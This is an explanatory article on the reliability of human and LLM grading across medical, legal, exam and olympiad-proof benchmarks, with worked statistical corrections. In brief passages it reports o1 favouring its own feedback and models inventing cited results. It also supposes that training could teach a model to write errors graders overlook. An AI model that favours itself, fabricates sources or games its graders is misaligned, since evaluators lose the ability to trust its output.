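*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, August 2026) found that OpenAI's o1 agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other. The study examined feedback for programming students who had to explain in plain English what a piece of code does. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 feedback messages, and o1 wrote another 90. Three researchers and o1 then scored all 360 on five criteria, such as whether the feedback identified a mistake and whether it avoided giving away the answer.

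The researchers graded each feedback message without knowing who had written it. For the total score, weighted kappa was 0.55 to 0.58 between the researchers and 0.31 to 0.41 between a researcher and o1. Compared with the researchers, o1 gave higher scores to its own feedback and lower scores to the teaching assistants'.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results. The researchers in the feedback study had helped develop the rubric and practised together in three rounds of 20 messages, discussing their disagreements each time. The model received the finished rubric but not the experience or the agreed scores. The researchers' preparation would raise agreement among them without helping the model. The model was also much older than those in the GCSE study, and it graded some of its own output.

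The models' age can't explain every poor result, though. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* that models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked answers to structured physics questions much as human markers did, but their rankings of essays were almost unrelated to the markers'.

To find out how much the practice mattered, researchers could give a current model the 60 practice messages with their agreed scores and have it grade the other 300.

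### When graders are noisy

A model can agree with examiners better than they agree with each other and still make errors of its own, as in the German university exams. With an examiner reliability of 0.65, an error-free grader would reach an agreement of 0.81, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.75 in English. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation when graders are about equally strict and use a similar range of scores.

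A language model may agree well with human examiners because it has learned from the writing of many people, so its score may be close to the average that many examiners would give. That average is less noisy than a single examiner's score. Agreement would also rise if the model and the examiners made the same errors.

This also means a model looks better when researchers compare it with a consensus than with a single examiner. If the errors are independent, GPT-5.5's agreement of 0.75 with each English examiner implies about 0.83 with the average of the two. Setting that against the examiners' agreement of 0.65 with each other would exaggerate the model's advantage. Fox and colleagues refer to agreement with the "examiner consensus", but they avoid this problem by comparing the model with one examiner at a time.

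### Experts write the mark scheme and a model applies it

In many benchmarks, experts now list what a good answer must contain, and a model checks each answer against the list. This keeps the experts' knowledge in the grading without paying them again to grade each new model's answers.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses this method for health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts physicians had given to test this grading. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, mostly when an answer was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between the model and physicians.

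GPT-4.1's macro F1 score was 0.709, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the judge finds. Macro F1 averages this score with the F1 score for "not met". Including "not met" matters because the physicians considered 77% of the criteria met, so a judge that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

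Graders' strictness seems to have little effect when criteria are yes-or-no. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variance in their verdicts. Missing context and ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement more than stricter training for graders.

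In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 282 real questions from patients with pancreatic cancer and their families. Two oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) wrote separate lists of criteria for each question. AI models polished and merged the lists, and a third fellow made the final choice. GPT-5 then graded the answers against 3,130 criteria.

As a check, two fellows graded answers to 40 of the questions, using 424 criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.528 between GPT-5 and a fellow and 0.518 between the two fellows. The F1 scores were also close, at 0.838 and 0.855. These seem to be ordinary F1 scores, so they can't be compared with HealthBench's 0.709.

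Zhao and colleagues also let GPT-5 write the criteria. The models ranked in roughly the same order, but their scores rose by 17.9 percentage points on average. A model could therefore write a mark scheme for ranking models roughly, but not for deciding whether an answer is good enough.

Even an expert can't list every possible mistake in advance. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score on the fellows' criteria, but it made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. The researchers caught these errors separately, by having two models with web search check each claim.

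German tax law exams show how hard it can be to test a language model as a grader. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) split the reference answers to 115 university exam questions into 752 statements, each worth between 0.5 and 13 points. GPT-4o decided how many points an answer earned for each statement. This is closer to real exam grading than yes-or-no criteria are, because an answer can earn partial credit.

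Three people with a background in tax law checked a sample of 101 statements, many of which had received partial credit. All three graded the same 20 statements and agreed completely on only 3, with an intraclass correlation of 0.367. Yet GPT-4o's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.718 with the human scores on 59 statements, so GPT-4o and the human graders ordered about 86% of pairs of statements the same way, leaving aside ties.

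Wind and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o captures the average expert judgment even though individual experts differ. But only one person graded each of 39 of the 59 statements, so at most 20 of the human scores can be averages over three people. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.367, even an error-free judge would correlate with them at only about 0.61. GPT-4o's result is surprisingly high by comparison. The 20 shared statements may have been unusually difficult, or the reliability estimate may be too imprecise. A larger sample with at least two grades for every statement would settle this.

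| Benchmark | Judge | Agreement between experts | Agreement between judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 55% to 75% | 55% to 75% |
| PanCanBench | GPT-5 | Kappa 0.518 | Kappa 0.528 |
| German tax law exams | GPT-4o | Intraclass correlation 0.367 | Kendall's tau 0.718 |

In HealthBench and PanCanBench, the judge is about as good as one more expert, which is useful but not a very high standard when the experts often disagree.

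### Correcting a judge's scores

Researchers can use a sample of expert grades to measure and correct a judge's consistent errors. But *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most projects either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes such as combining several prompts.

Suppose a judge marks 690 of a new model's 1,000 answers as correct. Lecturers then grade a random 100 of those answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

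| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturers accept | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Lecturers reject | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The simplest correction starts with the lecturers' result and adjusts it for the luck of the sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it as

corrected score = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

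The judge accepted 69% of all the answers but only 66% of the sample, so the sample was probably slightly worse than the rest. With the weight λ set to 1, the corrected score is 60 + (69 − 66), or 63%. Researchers normally choose λ to minimize the error, so a poor judge counts for less. The same correction works for exam points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's error rates instead. Here the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of the incorrect ones (its specificity). If θ is the true share of correct answers, the judge should accept a share p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

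θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.65

With these error rates, the judge's raw score is too high for any model that gets less than 75% right and too low for any model that gets more. Gaps between models also shrink, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

The two corrected scores, 63% and 65%, differ by much less than their uncertainty. The typical error is about 4.3 points for the simple correction and 6.4 for the one based on error rates. Using only the lecturers' 100 grades would give a typical error of 4.9 points. The error-rate correction is less accurate than those grades alone because dividing by 0.6 magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates.

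Even with the simple correction, the 100 lecturer grades give an estimate only as precise as about 130 would without the judge, which saves the lecturers about an hour and a half at three minutes per answer. If the judge agreed with the lecturers on 95 of the 100 answers instead of 82, the estimate would be as precise as one from more than 300 lecturer grades alone.

### A new sample for each generation of models

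The advantage of the error-rate method is that researchers could estimate the rates once, from a large sample, and reuse them for later models. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model's answers.

Suppose a new model writes more convincing wrong answers, and the judge rejects 50% of them instead of 70%. If 60% of the model's answers are correct and the judge still accepts 90% of those, it will accept 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%, of all the model's answers. Correcting this score with the old error rates gives (0.74 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6, or 73%. The new model then appears to be 8 points ahead of an older one that gets 65% right, when it is actually 5 points behind.

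Fiedler found such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 with answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 with answers by Gemma 3. On mathematics questions, it scored 0.67 and 0.64. It was necessary to check answers from both models to learn that the judge's error rates were similar for the two models in mathematics but not in biology.

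Researchers therefore need expert grades for a random sample of each new model's answers, or at least for each generation of models. They can use the lecturers' grades from 2024 to help choose a prompt for SciEx, but not to estimate how often a judge will miss an error in a much better model's proof.

A correction only makes the average score more accurate. It doesn't show which of the judge's grades are wrong, so it can't settle whether a particular proof is valid. It also treats the lecturers' grades as correct. If the lecturers are too generous to well-written answers, the corrected score will be too high.

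## Can lecturers grade models that outscore their students?

Lecturers can usually grade a model that outscores their students, because they know the subject better than the students do and have more time than the exam allows. But the grading gets harder, because the model's mistakes are rare and easy to miss, and a correct answer may use a method that the mark scheme doesn't cover. On research problems, the answer may also go beyond what the grader knows.

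### Scores near full marks

The best model in SciEx earned 59% of the points in 2024, so a better model could still score much higher. When several models earn nearly every point, their scores are too close to show which is best.

Grading errors also matter more when models make few mistakes. Suppose one model makes a serious mistake in 2 of every 100 answers and another in 4. The lecturer notices 70% of the mistakes and wrongly sees a mistake in 2% of the correct answers. On average, the lecturer will report 3.4 mistakes per 100 answers for the better model and 4.7 for the other. More than half of the better model's reported mistakes are false alarms, and its error rate looks about 30% lower than the other model's when it is actually 50% lower.

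The lecturer would have to grade about 1,700 answers from each model before the gap between the models was twice its typical error. At three minutes per answer, grading both models would take 170 hours. The lecturer would have little trouble grading a model that got 40 of every 100 answers wrong, because only about 4% of the answers marked wrong would actually be correct.

Harder questions spread the scores out again, which is one reason to test models on research problems. But the harder the questions are, the fewer people can grade the answers.

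### Correct answers that don't fit the mark scheme

Suppose an exam asks for a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The lecturer expects induction, so the mark scheme gives 1 point for checking the case n = 1 and 3 points for showing that each case implies the next. One examinee instead writes the sum forwards and, underneath, backwards. Each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so twice the sum is 2n², and the sum is n². This proof is complete, but it earns no points under the scheme.

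Any lecturer would recognise this proof and give it full points anyway. This is harder when a step relies on a theorem the grader has never heard of. When Schmitt and colleagues looked at why mathematicians had disagreed about the research-level proofs in IMProofBench, they found that the second grader sometimes didn't know that a result cited by the model existed and applied, and so marked the solution as incorrect.

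This kind of error lowers a model's score for using a correct result that the grader doesn't know. Graders can often avoid it by looking up the cited result, but models also make up results, so graders have to check that the result exists and that its conditions hold.

### The University of Tokyo exams of 2026

Applicants to the University of Tokyo take the university's own exam, which requires many written answers, and a national exam called the Common Test. The university's exam counts for 440 of the 550 total points, and the Common Test counts for the other 110. In 2026 the Japanese startup LifePrompt gave both exams to language models, and instructors from Kawaijuku, a large cram school, graded the written answers.

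OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 points on the science exam and 452 on the humanities exam. The highest scores among successful applicants were 453 and 434, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that the model got all 120 points in mathematics for science applicants, compared with 38 in the previous year's experiment.

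Scores in world history were much worse. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports 25% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5.2 was judged to have "knowledge but weak logical connections", so the instructors evidently didn't let fluent prose make up for a weak argument. They also took points off some answers for exceeding the required length.

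It isn't clear whether the 25% is the score for the whole subject or, according to Kyodo News, only for the essay-style questions. If it is for the whole 60-point subject, GPT-5.2 lost 45 points there, almost half of all the points it lost on the humanities exam.

The comparison with the best applicants is weaker than it looks because university examiners graded the applicants, while Kawaijuku's instructors graded the models. More generous grading would fully explain GPT-5.2's 50-point lead in science only if it added about 11% of the points on the university's exam. An extra 4% would explain the 18-point lead in humanities, and examiners can easily differ by that much on essays.

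### A rival school's grades

Toshin, another cram school, ran its own test on the days of the exam. *【東進調査】2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and two other models scored over 80% on both the science and humanities exams. The school's teaching staff wrote model answers and a mark scheme on the day of the exam, and the graders used them to award points, including partial credit.

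| | Kawaijuku | Toshin |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Exams in the total | University's exam and Common Test | University's exam only |
| Form of the questions | Images | Text, with images of the figures |
| GPT-5.2, science | 503 of 550 (91%) | Over 80% |
| GPT-5.2, humanities | 452 of 550 (82%) | Over 80% |
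| Mathematics for humanities applicants | Full marks for GPT-5.2 | Full marks for all three models |

The two schools graded different answers, and their totals cover different exams, so the results can't show how closely the two sets of instructors would agree on the same script.

Kawaijuku's and Toshin's totals are at least compatible. Kawaijuku gave GPT-5.2 503 points in science, of which at least 393 came from the university's exam, because the Common Test is worth only 110. That is at least 89% of the exam's 440 points. Toshin's highest score was just under 90%, for Claude, and GPT-5.2 came third, so Toshin may have given GPT-5.2 almost the same science score as Kawaijuku did or a considerably lower one.

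The clearest comparison is mathematics for humanities applicants, where both schools gave GPT-5.2 full marks. This is weak evidence that their graders were equally strict, since graders with different standards would still give a flawless answer full marks.

History would be a better test. Toshin criticised the models' answers in Japanese history because they tended to summarise the documents in the question instead of restating them in the historical terms the examiners wanted. Kawaijuku also found GPT-5.2 weak in history. If the two schools exchanged their history scripts and regraded them, they could find out how much of GPT-5.2's low score was due to its answers and how much to the graders.

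### Who graded the olympiad proofs?

Mathematical olympiads are a harder test for graders because each problem requires a full proof. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth 7 points each, for a total of 42. Its American counterpart, the USAMO, uses the same format.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had expert judges grade models' solutions to the 2025 USAMO within hours of the problems' release. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%. The researchers worked at academic institutions, not for the models' developers, and two judges graded each solution independently. The grades are probably quite reliable, partly because most of the proofs were so bad. They also showed that the models' high scores on contests with numerical answers were weak evidence of their ability to write proofs.

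Four months later, Google and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 points at the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. Google's Demis Hassabis, quoted by Willison, said that IMO coordinators, who grade the contest, had officially graded and certified his company's results. He didn't say how many coordinators graded each proof. Three former IMO medallists independently graded each of OpenAI's proofs, according to The Express Tribune (2025).

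OpenAI used more graders per proof than many benchmarks do, but it organised the grading of its own model. Having three graders work separately protects against one person's carelessness, but not against a mark scheme more generous than the official one, and the official schemes are confidential. OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could at least check them.

*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes AI company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Normally, coordinators use the confidential mark scheme, hear from the contestants' team leaders, and consult other coordinators and the person responsible for the problem. A team leader can explain an unusual solution that the coordinators might otherwise reject, but a model has nobody in that role unless its developer provides someone.

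In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on the IMO. According to Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its model's solutions to the IMO organisers for grading. The article doesn't name a grader for Huawei's solutions or give the number of graders for either company.

The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four leading AI models and reported that all four scored 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did. The IMO no longer separates the best models from one another, though it still does so for very good young mathematicians.

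| Solutions | Graders | Independent of the developer? | More than one grader per proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025, several models | Expert judges | Yes | Yes, two |
| IMO 2025, Google | IMO coordinators | Yes | Not stated |
| IMO 2025, OpenAI | Former IMO medallists | OpenAI organised the grading | Yes, three |
| IMO 2026, Xiaohongshu | IMO organisers, according to the company | Yes | Not stated |
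| IMO 2026, Huawei | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### From graders to reviewers

Graders of the 2026 USAMO solutions already relied heavily on language models. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, three LLM judges scored each solution. If their scores were within one point of each other, the researchers used the lowest, because LLM judges tend to be too generous. The researchers then reviewed every solution by hand.

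For two of the problems, the team assumed that the three judges had together found every issue in the solutions. The human reviewers then mostly checked that different solutions lost the same number of points for similar issues. This made the work manageable, but the reviewers would probably have missed any error that all three judges had missed.

Language models of the same generation may well overlook the same errors, so three of them are less reliable than three independent readers. The team could have estimated how many errors the judges missed by having someone check a random sample of these solutions without seeing what they had found.

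The team had to rewrite most of the mark schemes by hand, and small wording problems still misled the LLM judges. *Beyond Benchmarks* identifies these problems as a major source of disagreement between the human and automated grades. A human expert can often guess what an unclear rule was meant to reward, but the LLM judges often got it wrong.

### How closely do graders of proofs agree?

IMProofBench gives the most detailed figures on agreement between graders. Several mathematicians graded solutions to 18 of its questions, which produced 144 pairs of grades. Cohen's kappa for the overall grade was 0.40, and Schmitt and colleagues consider the grades moderately reliable.

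The mathematicians agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic and 68.9% on whether it showed mathematical insight.

These differences matter more as models improve. Nearly everyone accepts a wrong final answer as grounds for rejecting a solution, but once most final answers are right, the grade depends mainly on the logic, where the graders disagree most.

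*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of several thousand model-written proofs, uses a simpler scale. Its judges labelled each proof correct or incorrect without seeing the model's name, and wrote down their reasons. They could also comment on single sentences. These comments make disputes easier to settle, because another expert can see exactly where a judge found an error.

The judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, and did so for less than 3% of the proofs. This is encouraging, but it measures the judges' confidence rather than their accuracy. A judge who doesn't know a theorem may be quite sure that a proof using it is wrong.

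After several hundred proofs, the judges also began to receive summaries written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The summaries could have led them to repeat the model's mistakes, so the researchers compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the judges' before and after the change. They found no significant difference, which makes a large bias unlikely, though a small one could have gone unnoticed.

### Can experts judge work beyond their own ability?

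The argument against using experts as the standard is that graders can only catch errors they can recognise. If a model knows more than they do, some of its errors will look correct to them, and some of its correct answers will look wrong. Above a certain level, the grades would reflect the graders' knowledge more than the model's. The problem could be worse if training rewarded the model for pleasing human graders, since it might have learned to write mistakes that people overlook.

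This argument doesn't apply to most university exams. A model that outscores every student hasn't necessarily outdone the lecturer, who set the questions and knows the answers. The top applicant in Tokyo had a time limit, while a cram school instructor can spend an hour on one answer and ask a colleague. The argument is much stronger for research, where there may be no reference answer and the grader may never have solved the problem.

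Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes some trial and error to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check 83 and 97 by multiplying them. Similarly, someone reading a proof has to follow each step but doesn't have to come up with it. Mathematicians regularly check proofs they couldn't have found themselves.

However, a proof is easy to check only if it's complete. If the author skips the hardest step, the reader has to supply it or show that it fails, which may be as hard as solving the problem. The teams in Zurich and at First Proof found that models' proofs often have this problem. A sensible rule is to withhold full points until the examinee supplies the missing step.

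A panel can also notice more errors than one grader can. If each grader independently notices 80% of the serious errors they are able to recognise, two graders will together notice 96% of these errors, and three will notice 99%.

But suppose that a fifth of the flawed proofs contain only an error that nobody on the panel would recognise. One grader will then catch 64% of the flawed proofs, two will catch 77%, and three will catch 79%. Adding more graders like them will never raise the share above 80%. To exceed that, the panel would need someone who can recognise errors the others can't.

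Researchers can test a grading panel by planting errors in correct proofs and counting how many the graders find. If the graders find 15 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The rate for a model's own errors could be lower, because people can only plant errors they understand.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this problem by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or results that Lean has already checked. If a step is missing or wrong, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing it looks to a reader.

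Checking proofs in Lean helps most when a model proves a conjecture in a field that few mathematicians know well. Hardly anyone could referee such a proof, but Lean can check it even if no one follows the argument.

Experts still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, since the two can differ in small ways. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who overlooks this might prove an easier claim. But checking a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

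Lean is less useful for grading an ordinary exam script. It can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't assign partial credit to an incomplete one. A person or model must also translate the script into Lean first, and might repair a gap while doing so. The Lean version would then be correct even though the examinee's proof was not. A benchmark could avoid this problem by asking models to submit proofs in Lean, but it would then also test how well they write Lean.

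### Why essays have no equivalent

A program can check the dates and names in a world history essay, but the essay has no single precise statement for a computer to prove. GPT-5.2's essays in Tokyo apparently had enough facts, but lost points because the facts didn't form a good explanation. To grade an explanation, someone has to decide which causes matter most, whether the essay connects them properly and whether it answers the question. Historians may reasonably disagree about all three, and no set of axioms can settle their disagreements.

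An essay is also harder to check than a proof because its worst fault may be an omission. A grader can find every sentence true and still not notice that the most important cause is missing, unless they know the subject well enough to think of it themselves.

With essays, researchers can use several experts and give them more time, but the experts may still disagree a lot, as graders did on the professional work in GDPval. If two strong models' scores differ by less than the experts' scores for the same essay, the fairest result is a tie.
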